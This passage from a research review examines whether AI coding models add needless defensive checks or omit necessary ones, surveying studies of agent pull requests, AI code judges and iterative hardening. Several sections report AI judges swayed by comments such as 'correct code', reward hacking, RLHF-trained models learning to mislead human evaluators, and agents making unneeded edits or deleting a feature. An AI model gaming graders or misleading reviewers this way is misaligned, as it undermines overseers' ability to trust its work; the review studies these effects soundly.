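"Less robust" has a narrow meaning here, though. Li and colleagues extracted every basic condition from each function, such as `x > 5`, including the conditions that control loops. Let *A* be the set of conditions in the model's function and *B* the set in the human one. The robustness score is

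$$\text{RRI} = \frac{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B|}{|B|} - 1$$

The first term in the numerator counts the human conditions that the model reproduced, and the second counts conditions that only the model wrote. Li and colleagues set α to 1, so an extra condition counts as much as a reproduced one, and the formula reduces to |*A*|/|*B*| − 1. A negative score means only that the model wrote fewer conditions than the human did.

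Suppose the human function checks that a text exists and that a list isn't empty. A model that omits both checks and adds two pointless ones scores 0, the same as a perfect copy. The score also counts every condition in the human code as useful, although people write redundant checks too. The paper's remedy is a tool called RobGen, which encourages the model to write conditions or inserts them afterwards. In the earlier version, RobGen cut the share of less robust functions by 20.0%, but any added condition raises the score, so the result doesn't show that the additions were needed.

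The detailed figures in the earlier version suggest that models both omitted and added conditions. The largest model wrote 1.78 conditions per function, compared with 2.02 for the human developers. It reproduced only about 48% of the human conditions, or roughly one per function, so about 0.8 per function were conditions the human didn't write. The 0.8 figure is approximate because it combines two different averages. Many of these extra conditions are probably ordinary logic written another way, but nobody has sorted them into useful and useless ones.

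Exception handling showed no clear excess or shortage. Between 1% and 3% of the models' functions contained a `try` block, compared with 2% to 3% of the human ones. That is at most about five functions per model, too few to conclude much. Still, it is weak evidence that imitation doesn't fully explain surplus handlers, because these models predate the 2025 shift to training on automatically checkable rewards and showed no obvious habit of catching every exception. However, the public complaints were mostly about Python, where the habits in the training data may differ.

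The four models were also small and are now old. Two were DeepSeekCoder models from January 2024, two were Qwen2.5-Coder models from September 2024, and the largest had about 7 billion parameters. Size made a difference even within that range. In the earlier version, 45.8% of functions from the smaller Qwen model were less robust than the human ones, compared with 33.9% for the larger one. The study is good evidence that small models of 2024 left out useful checks, but it doesn't measure how often agents in late 2026 do.

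### Construction-safety scripts with little error handling

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) reports a lower count of defensive code. The study looks at what might happen if construction workers asked a chatbot to build their safety calculators. ("Vibe coding" is Karpathy's term for having a model write a program without paying much attention to the code.) An AI model wrote 150 requests in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a labourer. Three other models each wrote a Python script for every request, producing 450 scripts. An AI judge then recorded whether each script contained error handling for bad data, such as a `try` block.

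| Model | Released | Scripts that ran | Scripts with error handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | First half of 2025 | 93.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Late 2024 | 68.0% | 23.3% |

Overall, 16% of the scripts had error handling. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 scripts, and their grades closely matched the judge's. All three models were fast and inexpensive, and were roughly one to two years old by April 2026. Uddin chose them because people on a building site would probably use the free versions of popular chatbots.

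These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear against the idea that models handle too many errors, because of the instructions the models received. Uddin told them never to ask the user for input, to write realistic values into the script wherever information was missing, and to make it run without human help. A script whose only inputs are numbers the model wrote can't receive a mistyped number, so by the test for performative caution, a handler for mistyped input would have been surplus in many of these scripts. It would become useful if somebody later connected the script to a form that workers fill in. The study also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether a programmer given the same instructions would have written more handlers.

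The most serious problem was that about 45% of the scripts that ran got the safety logic wrong, which error handling also wouldn't have fixed. One of Uddin's examples is a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of 2 where US regulations require 4. The script runs without raising an exception, so an error handler would have nothing to catch.

### CodeRabbit counted missing checks

One widely read comparison, a January 2026 Stack Overflow article, seems to support the opposite view. It states that AI-written pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) were "almost twice as likely to check for errors". Oddly, the article lists this among the problems with AI code, next to insecure password handling. A reader could take the figure as a measurement of performative caution.

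CodeRabbit, which did the research, reported the opposite in *Our new report* (2025). It wrote that "error handling and exception-path gaps" were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests, and explained that AI code "often omits null checks, early returns, guardrails" and thorough exception logic. (A null check tests whether a value is missing.) Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also describes the finding as missing error handling. The January article reversed this result, which is surprising because CodeRabbit sponsored the article and the text refers to the company as "we". The article also gives the sample as 470 repositories, when it was 470 pull requests.

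Of those 470 pull requests, CodeRabbit classed 320 as written with AI and 150 as human. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each and the human ones 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. CodeRabbit identified AI involvement from signs such as commit messages and assumed that everything else was human work. Some of the "human" pull requests may therefore contain AI code, which would probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

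Other features of the study could make the difference look larger. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so a longer change can contain more of them. Help Net Security notes that automated tools did the reviewing, so an issue is something a tool flagged, not necessarily a confirmed bug. CodeRabbit also sells automated code review, and its report ends by inviting readers to try the product.

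Independent studies have found mixed results on whether agents' pull requests cause more problems overall than human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of receiving a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain changes that introduce bugs. Both findings could be right because the studies measured different outcomes. Neither study separates errors caused by missing checks from other errors.

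Even if CodeRabbit's figure for error handling is accurate, it isn't evidence against surplus checks in AI-written code. A pull request can omit the one check that matters and still contain five unnecessary ones, and the category for error-handling gaps would include only the omission.

### Newer evidence from coding agents

As of late 2026, no study seems to have counted the exception handlers in code changes by agents and by people and judged whether each was needed. That comparison would be the most relevant to the complaint. The closest work on agents' pull requests looks at related coding habits.

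Logging is a kind of defensive code that helps operators learn about errors that don't crash the program. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests from 81 repositories with human ones and found that agents changed logging less often. If agents added more defensive code of every kind, they would probably add more log messages too. The result suggests that any excess is limited to certain kinds, though a change to logging isn't necessarily an addition.

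*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined build files, which contain the instructions for turning source code into a finished program. AI agents introduced 364 "code smells", or signs of poor quality, across 66 files. About one in six of these (63) were missing error handling. GitHub's Copilot introduced 226 smells across 266 build files, while the agent Devin introduced 23 across 195. The agents also removed existing problems from 31 files.

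Static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, also finds missing checks. C has no exceptions, and its functions often report failure through their return values, so a programmer who ignores those values in effect swallows the error. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), code from a DeepSeek model drew 17,010 warnings for ignored return values. These pushed its total for this group of defects far above those of the other models and the human programmers, which ranged from 4,360 to 7,583. OpenAI's model had the profile closest to the human one in C, so this is hardly a trait of AI code in general. All the models also declared more unused parameters than the human programmers did, but these are surplus code rather than defensive code.

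More recent agents still miss unusual inputs, although this was a minor cause of failure in *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require coordinated changes in several repositories. *CrossSWE* sorted failed attempts by their main cause. Unhandled edge cases or exceptional inputs accounted for 14.6% of DeepSeek's failures, a relatively high share among the five models tested. The most common cause for every model was a mismatch between repositories, which accounted for 44.2% of the GPT model's failures. The benchmark doesn't count failures by human programmers.

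The pattern is different when agents look for bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents reported with those that project maintainers had fixed. On average, 13.9% of the agents' findings concerned an unhandled degenerate value, an extreme case such as an empty list, compared with 9.1% of the maintainers' fixes. All 14 agent configurations tested had a higher share than the maintainers. Agents may give more weight than maintainers to cases that rarely matter, or they may find real faults that maintainers haven't yet fixed. The study concerns reviewing code rather than writing it, but it shows that current agents can think of unusual values when that is their task.

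### Too many checks inside, too few at the boundary?

Both kinds of evidence could be right if models put checks in the wrong places. They might over-check values that come from trusted code inside the program and under-check data that arrives at a system boundary. The following made-up function, which shows a customer an invoice on a website, does both:

```python
def show_invoice(request):
    invoice = invoices.find(request.args["id"])
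    total = invoice.total()      # always returns a number
    if total is None:
        total = 0
    return render(invoice, total)
```

The check on `total` can never fail, because the program's own code guarantees that `total` is a number. But the function doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to the person asking for it, so anyone who changes the invoice number in the web address could read another customer's invoice. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference. A reader skimming the code would see the check on `total` as a sign of care, though it isn't where a check is needed.

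The evidence for over-checking inside programs comes mainly from ParanoiaEval's avoidance tasks, in which the repository had already ruled out the failure. The evidence for under-checking at boundaries is more indirect. In CodeRabbit's sample, insecure object references were almost twice as common in AI pull requests as in human ones, and injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile input as code, were also more common. These flaws are often failures to check or clean data from outside. CodeRabbit's security total also includes other faults, such as hardcoded secrets, so it isn't a count of missing boundary checks. The ignored return values in C partly fit the pattern of under-checking at boundaries, because many of the calls, such as opening a file, depend on conditions outside the program.

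The Java study fits the hypothesis less well. The missing checks were mostly at the start of a function, which isn't necessarily a system boundary. Checking arguments makes sense in a public library function, which anyone may call, but could be redundant in a private helper function. Li and colleagues didn't separate these cases, so some of their "shortfalls" may be checks the model was right to leave out. Others could be omissions in internal code, where the hypothesis predicts too many checks.

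The age of the models could also explain much of the conflict. The small models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2024, and Uddin's from 2024 and 2025, while ParanoiaEval tested coding agents in 2026. Developers may have responded to code with too few checks by training models to add more, and gone too far. But this can't be the full explanation, because recent agents in CrossSWE still omitted checks they needed. The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues allowed at most 300 tokens for a single function, which leaves little room for elaborate precautions, whereas an agent in ParanoiaEval could edit and test a whole repository.

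If the same model both adds surplus checks and omits necessary ones, that would be some evidence for the missing-context explanation, since a model that lacks the context to distinguish safe values from dangerous ones will sometimes check the safe ones and sometimes leave the dangerous ones unchecked. A grader that reads code could produce the same mixture, because surplus checks are visible in the code and missing ones aren't.

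Testing the hypothesis properly requires counting needless internal checks and missing boundary checks in the same code, and none of these studies does that. Li and colleagues come close, since their formula includes both the human conditions the model left out and the conditions it added. But the formula lets an addition cancel an omission, and it doesn't record whether either mattered or where the data came from. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also covers both directions, sorting 170 security failures in agentic systems into omission, inadequacy and introduction. But its sample contains only confirmed failures, so it excludes needless checks that did no harm.

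## How human reviewers and AI judges respond to careful-looking code

If graders reward the look of care, adding careful-looking code to a program should raise its score even when the program behaves the same. Researchers have tested AI judges this way with comments, variable names and unused functions, but apparently not with error handling. The evidence about people is mixed. They often misjudge whether code is secure, but maintainers complain about surplus code and sometimes remove it.

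### Six changes that don't affect what a program does

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked AI judges whether programs were correct, then changed the programs' superficial features and asked again. The programs were people's answers to beginner-level contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers chose 200 problems and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, for a total of 2,000 programs. They deleted the original comments to keep them from influencing the verdict. The judges saw the problem and the code, but no reference solution or test results.

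The researchers then made six kinds of change:

- Self-declared correctness: a comment at the top reads "correct code".
- Authority: a comment implies that an expert wrote the program.
- Reverse authority: a comment implies that a beginner wrote it, for example "I'm new to coding".
- Misleading task: two or three comments describe the program's purpose wrongly.
- Variable renaming: random strings of 24 letters replace the names of the variables.
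- Illusory complexity: the program gains a function that it never calls.

A reliable judge would give the same verdicts before and after. The table shows how often two of the six judges accepted Python programs as correct. (Moon and colleagues reported accuracy, so the figures for wrong programs are 100 minus theirs.)

| Version of the program | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct programs accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong programs accepted |
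|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 36.9% | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Self-declared correctness | 92.2% | 49.0% | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Authority | 84.6% | 39.2% | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Reverse authority | 79.6% | 29.0% | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Misleading task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| Variable renaming | 87.3% | 44.6% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 81.6% | 43.2% |

Both judges accepted more than a third of the wrong programs before any change. Adding the words "correct code" raised that to almost half. It also raised the acceptance of correct programs, because it made the judges more lenient towards all programs, not better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

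Results were similar for the other judges and languages. The "correct code" comment produced the largest upward shift, averaging 24.7 points for one of Meta's Llama models and 28.7 for a smaller Llama model. Wrong descriptions of the task produced the largest downward shift, averaging 15.3 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell by 26.7 points when the comments described a different task. Claims of expertise had a weaker and less consistent effect.

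Renaming variables to random 24-letter names makes a program harder for a person to read, yet it made the judges more lenient in 80% of the comparisons. In a follow-up with Gemini, single-character names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more characters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. So AI judges respond to surface features, but not always the ones a human reader would take as signs of care.

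### Adding functions that never run

The unused function is the closest of the six changes to performative caution, since it adds code without affecting the result. Moon and colleagues took these functions from correct solutions to other contest problems, so each was sensible code but unrelated to the program it was added to. Adding one function changed accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction. On Python programs, GPT-4o became stricter and Gemini more lenient.

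The direction became clearer when the researchers added more of them. They tried this only with Gemini and only in Python.

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs when they contained eight unused functions. It also became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, with the gap between its acceptance rates shrinking from about 43 points to 36.

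The programs had by then become five to six times as long, so the judge may have been responding to length rather than apparent sophistication. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. They suggest that a lone unused function has mixed effects because it lengthens the program but also makes it seem less coherent or complete to the judge.

As a possible remedy, they also had the judge write test cases before giving its verdict. This cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1. But an unused function still made Gemini more lenient, and its accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

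None of the six changes adds error handling or input validation, so extending the results to defensive code is an inference. Defensive code could sway judges more than these changes did, or less. A needless check for a missing value might persuade a judge more easily because it looks as if it belongs in the program, unlike an answer to a different contest problem. But such a check may be only two lines long, and Gemini's leniency became pronounced only after the researchers had added four whole functions. The six judges are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025.

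The evidence about the effect of security claims is stronger than the evidence about the effect of careful-looking code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) reports that five of six models missed markedly more flaws when a description presented the code as secure. A comment such as "safely handles missing data" is also a claim, and it might sway a judge even if the check below it does not.

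### AI reviewers that ask for more

Newer results suggest that AI judges don't automatically prefer code that looks diligent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and reran a selection of the methods. In one method, a static analyser lists problems in the code, the model fixes them, and the cycle repeats. This reduced the number of problems the analyser found, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. Telling models to write high-quality code barely changed the judges' scores. Neither experiment isolated the effect of defensive code, but a judge that strongly favoured visible diligence would probably have rewarded both methods.

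AI reviewers can also encourage surplus code by requesting it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to comments from CodeRabbit's automated reviewer. In 42.0% of the cases where developers disagreed with a comment, the suggestion was valid but didn't fit how they wanted to write that code. Often they had deliberately chosen a simple solution, for instance in a prototype, a temporary workaround or a stand-in used only for testing. In another 10.0%, the suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change. These categories don't separate requests for extra checks from other requests, but they suggest that the reviewer applied the same standards to throwaway code as to production code.

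An agent that reviews code and also edits it may act on such suggestions itself. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. The instruction to "fix" the code may have implied that something was wrong with it. When the agents worked with a separate rule checker that reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. At least for these three models, the unnecessary edits depended on whether the agent had an outside signal that the work was finished.

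### Reward models and length

Reward models could shape coding habits more directly than reviewers do, because training pushes a model towards whatever its reward model scores highly. Most research on reward models' biases concerns ordinary text rather than code. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises evidence that longer answers are slightly more common among those people prefer, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies this skew. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how a model can then learn that longer answers reliably score higher, whether or not they are more helpful or accurate.

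If reward models favour longer code, needless checks could spread just because they add lines. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for a length bias using mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model scored padded answers higher, while some of the best current ones overcorrected and scored them lower. Removing the bias cleanly is difficult because length sometimes reflects useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes cases where balancing length in the training data also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences.

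Kadam identifies two training mechanisms that might make AI code longer than necessary and notes that researchers have not directly studied how either affects code quality. The first is the length bias of reward models. The second is the calculation used in the group-average training described earlier, which can lengthen responses, especially incorrect ones, even if the grader does not favor length. If it also lengthens code, some of the excess could arise even when nobody prefers longer code.

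No published test seems to have measured whether a reward model for code gives a program a higher score when extra comments, exception handlers or apparent security measures are added without changing its behaviour. Reinforcement learning against a crude grader can even push models towards sparser code. Kadam's review includes models that learned to satisfy a single automated quality measure by writing trivial code, which gives an analyser little to flag.

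### How well people judge code

In an early user study by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam summarises, participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The result does not show where this misplaced confidence came from. Participants may have trusted the assistant itself rather than any particular feature of the code.

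In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on such judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. On programming problems, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

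This is the best evidence that human graders can reward the appearance of quality, but the programs became convincing by getting harder to read and containing fewer of the obvious errors people usually check for, rather than by looking careful. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but were still partly wrong. This gives some support to the explanation based on weak tests, since weak tests also let programs with hidden errors pass.

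Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested judgements of security as well as correctness. Three developers compared each pair of programs and chose the better one, spending a combined average of 23.4 minutes per pair. They failed to pick the correct program in 15.1% of the correctness tasks and the more secure program in 40.3% of the security tasks. Guessing would fail in about half, so the developers did only modestly better than chance on security. A grader who can't tell which of two programs is safer may rely on visible precautions instead, though the study didn't test whether its developers did.

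*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with the agent in the Cursor editor. They inspected the changed lines after 67% of the responses that changed code, but read the agent's explanation after only 31%. Developers who had used Cursor before read the explanation after 18%. The code's appearance therefore probably affects developers' opinion of it more than the explanation does, but these figures don't show whether needless checks improve that opinion.

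### What developers remove or refuse

In *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit (a saved set of changes) that reversed earlier work. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. They then read 500 of these commits to find out why developers had made them.

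| Reason for reversing agents' code | Share |
|---|---|
| Overengineering, or side effects that nobody intended | 22.3% |
| Code that didn't work correctly | 22.1% |
| Poorly written code | 17.7% |
| Trouble with the outside packages that the code relies on | 12.5% |

Overengineering is part of the most common reason, but the published summary groups it with side effects, a different problem, and doesn't give its separate share. The combined reason appeared in about one more commit in the sample than code that didn't work correctly. Overengineering also covers more than defensive code, and could mean an elaborate class structure or a feature that nobody requested.

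Reversals are also rare. If the sample is representative, side effects and overengineering together led to reversals in about 0.6% of pull requests. Developers may still have disliked parts of the rest, since a maintainer who dislikes one needless `try` block would more likely delete it, or leave it in, than undo the whole change.

Agents' code doesn't always fare worse than human code by this measure. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, instead measured the removal of individual functions and classes, and their result was less favourable to agents. Among the functions and classes that were later removed, those added by agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 for those added by people.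 Quick removal might mean that developers regretted accepting the code, or just that people revise work faster with an agent. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that such results depend heavily on whether researchers track lines, files, commits or pull requests.

Maintainers can also refuse a change before it enters the project. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents' unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and more invasive than merged ones. Maintainers often asked for small changes with a single purpose and discouraged unrelated edits. In the sample from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that maintainers rejected for its size came from an agent.

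Still, we can learn little about surplus code from a rejection unless someone explains the reason for it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found an observable technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If a maintainer thought a pull request was bloated and closed it without comment, it would be in the last group.

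The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much needless code it contains. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on the same bug repairs. But 61% of the surplus edits were tests, which many reviewers would welcome, and 13% were documentation. To find unneeded code, the researchers removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks could be removed this way without causing a test to fail.

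They then ran most of those blocks on further inputs and found that 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or swallowing an exception on inputs close to the tested ones. The other 11% were guards that did nothing or checks that duplicated existing ones. Multiplying that 11% by the blocks' share of all code blocks in these repairs gives a rough estimate that only about 1% of all blocks were redundant in this way. Guards that do nothing may be less common in finished bug repairs than the public complaints suggest. The estimate leaves out handlers that make things worse, like the one that turns a database fault into a price of zero, because those do change behaviour.

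### Why a quick rater and a maintainer might disagree

A person who rates code for a training run usually sees one answer, or two side by side, and never has to work with the code again. A maintainer may read the same code many times, keep it consistent with later changes and explain it to newcomers. A needless check takes the rater a few seconds to read, but it adds a little to the maintainer's work for years.

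A maintainer who knows the codebase would probably recognise the check on `total` in the invoice example as needless, but a rater who sees only that function may reasonably give it some credit. Fear of blame may also lead reviewers to favour extra checks, because a missing check that crashes a website is easy to trace to the person who approved it, while nobody investigates a check that never fires.

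Some evidence suggests that people with more responsibility for a project scrutinise agents' code more closely. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core developers, who do much of a project's work, with peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally. Core developers modified 28.3% of the agent pull requests they accepted, versus 23.5% for peripheral developers. Most modifications were small, and core developers mainly restructured code and improved documentation. The difference in modification rates is modest, and the two groups may have given agents different tasks. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that projects that merged more agent code without review later had a heavier maintenance burden from it. Careful review may have prevented some of that burden, or well-run projects may both review more and need less repair.

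*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites a study by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench. Surplus code could be one of many reasons. The finding is about tests as graders, so it doesn't show how a human rater in a hurry would have judged the same patches.

Nobody appears to have settled the matter by having quick raters and a project's own maintainers assess the same code with and without a needless guard. ParanoiaEval's raters, who were outsiders to the projects, marked down precautions when they had the fact that showed these were unneeded. Knowledge of the project may therefore explain much of the difference between quick raters and maintainers, although that study didn't vary how much its raters knew.

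## What happens when a model is asked repeatedly to improve code

Ronacher worried about loops in which every pass adds another small defence. Researchers have tested a simple version, in which a model improves a program and then gets its own output back with the same request. If programs became less secure after repeated requests for more security, that would be strong evidence that careful-looking code can do harm.

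### Ten programs, four requests, ten rounds

Later papers on the subject mostly build on *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) by Shukla, Joshi and Syed. They started with ten C and Java programs that they considered secure. They gave each program to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with four kinds of request, each in a separate chain: add features, make the code more efficient, make it more secure, or just improve it. In each chain, the model revised its own output for ten rounds without human intervention. This produced 40 chains and 400 versions, 100 for each kind of request. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities with several static analysers and by hand.

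| Request | Vulnerabilities | Average per version |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 1.58 |
| Efficiency | 124 | 1.24 |
| Vague improvement | 67 | 0.67 |
| Security | 38 | 0.38 |

The best-known result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure appears only in the abstract, without the underlying counts, and isn't reported separately for the security requests. The starting count is also unclear, since the original programs were supposed to be secure.

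The 37.6% therefore doesn't measure the effect of hardening. Security requests led to the fewest vulnerabilities, about a quarter as many as requests for new features. In 27% of the security rounds, the program ended with fewer flaws than it started with. The rest weren't all harmful, because a round can also leave the number of flaws unchanged.

The design also makes harm easier to find than benefit. A program that starts with no known flaws can only stay the same or get worse at first, so the net improvements presumably came after earlier rounds had introduced flaws to fix. The experiment can't show how much the same requests would help a program that started out insecure.

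### What went wrong in the hardened versions

Shukla and colleagues describe three kinds of fault that appeared when the request was to improve security.

Some versions contained home-made cryptography or used standard cryptography incorrectly. These mistakes are hard to notice because badly encrypted text looks as scrambled as properly encrypted text and still decrypts correctly in tests. For example, many ciphers need a new number for each message. Code that reuses a number will appear to work, but it can reveal information about the messages.

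In other versions, the model had stacked layers of encryption or validation that worked badly together. Suppose one layer checks that a file name stays inside the user's folder, and a layer added in a later round then decodes special characters in the name. The program ends up opening a file under a name it never checked. Each layer looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer who sees only the newest change may well approve it. This fault comes closest of the three to performative caution, since the extra layer looks protective but weakens the program.

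The model also used outdated security patterns, meaning methods that were once recommended but are no longer safe. A familiar example is storing passwords with a fast, general-purpose hash function, which lets anyone who steals the database try guesses very quickly. Newer tools still do this occasionally. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five AI coding set-ups to build a login system. GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an unsuitable hash when the request didn't mention security, and a suitable one when it included the word "secure".

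Cryptographic errors made up 21.1% of the 38 vulnerabilities, which is only about eight cases, all from one model and ten starting programs. The eight may not be independent if a mistake from one round survived into the next. Shukla and colleagues classed none of the 38 as an error-handling flaw, so their study is no evidence that hardening requests produce the swallowed exceptions and invented default values that programmers complain about.

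### Complexity and vulnerabilities

More complex versions tended to have more vulnerabilities. The correlation was 0.64, so complexity could account statistically for about 41% of the variance in vulnerabilities. Each 10% rise in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities, whereas size alone would predict about 10% more if flaws were spread evenly through the code.

The correlation doesn't show that surplus checks made the programs less secure. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, counts the independent routes through a program. Every `if` adds one to the count, whether it is an essential check, a useless check or part of a new feature.

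Both numbers could also have risen because later versions had been through more rounds, so they probably contained more code and had more chances to pick up a mistake. Feature requests are another likely common cause, because they add code that can be wrong in ways unrelated to checks. Shukla and colleagues didn't compare the same program with and without surplus checks, which would be needed to show that the checks cause vulnerabilities.

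*SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long, multi-round tasks, found that code by newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, still grew more complex and wordy over successive rounds. However, it measures code quality, not security.

### Chains that lose defences

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, March 2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o. It used 24 small programs in Python and Java, averaging 124 lines, each with tests and working defences against a typical attack. The four kinds of request were much the same, and each chain again ran for ten rounds. In 43.7% of the 96 chains, the static analyser Semgrep found more vulnerabilities in the last version than in the first.

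| Request | Chains that degraded | Average lines changed | Correlation between lines changed and degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 52.8% | 79.6 | 0.156 |
| Vague improvement | 44.5% | 60.5 | 0.118 |
| Performance | 38.2% | 40.6 | 0.089 |
| Security hardening | 28.6% | 36.4 | 0.072 |

Even when every request in a chain asked the model to harden the program, more than a quarter of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. As in the earlier experiment, security requests did the least damage and feature requests did the most.

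These percentages are approximate. The design implies 24 chains for each kind of request, and no whole number out of 24 gives 28.6% (seven would be 29.2%). The four rates also average 41.0%, not 43.7%.

The last column is a reason for caution about the link with complexity. The kinds of request that changed more code had higher degradation rates, but within each kind, the amount of change was almost unrelated to whether a chain degraded. Lines changed and complexity are different measures, so this doesn't contradict the 0.64, but it shows how the kind of request can create an apparent link between the amount of code and the number of flaws.

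Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, this time counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Across the four kinds of request, 10.5% of chains degraded for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude and 4.2% for DeepSeek. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, was almost unchanged for Claude and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek. The degradation rates aren't comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which included minor vulnerabilities.

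The paper's three worked examples all involve missing or weakened defences, though none of the requests was about security. When asked to simplify code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block that swallowed exceptions. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check. Semgrep missed all three because it looks for known dangerous patterns, and deleting a check often leaves no such pattern behind. The examples support the complaint that AI-written code lacks necessary checks more than the complaint that it contains needless ones.

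### Making the defences hard to remove

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to list a program's defences and reject any new version that loses an important one. To find these defences, the system looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `auth`, and for common defensive patterns such as raising a permission error. It also traces backwards from dangerous operations, such as a database query, to find the checks that user input passes through. Finally, it applies fixed rules for each type of program, for instance that a query must keep user input separate from the database command.

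The model then writes a new version under these constraints, and the system accepts it only if:

- the program's own tests pass;
- Semgrep finds no additional serious vulnerabilities;
- the change stays within a limit on lines added and deleted;
- the important defences on the list are still there.

If a version fails, the system returns the reason to the model and allows another attempt. When the attempts run out, the system restores the last accepted version. The model can move a protected check elsewhere if it shows that the new code gives the same protection.

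The researchers tested the system on GPT-5-Nano and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for security defects that Semgrep can't detect, such as a missing check. These defects increased in 12.5% of chains without protection and in 2.1% with the full system. The percentages match 12 and 2 chains out of 96, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it depends on an AI reviewer's count.

A simpler safeguard, which only rejected versions with new Semgrep warnings, did worse than no safeguard, at 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model took a clean scan as a sign that larger rewrites were safe. Their figures don't support this, because the model changed almost as much code in total with the safeguard (71,348 lines) as without it (71,998). The difference in results, about eight chains, could also be due to chance.

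The full system completed fewer tasks than the unprotected model (77.1% compared with 100%) and rejected 38.9% of the versions it examined. It could also preserve needless code, because a function with `validate` in its name can end up on the list even if the check inside it can never fail. The limit on the size of changes slows the growth of such code but doesn't remove what is already there.

### Evidence from newer models

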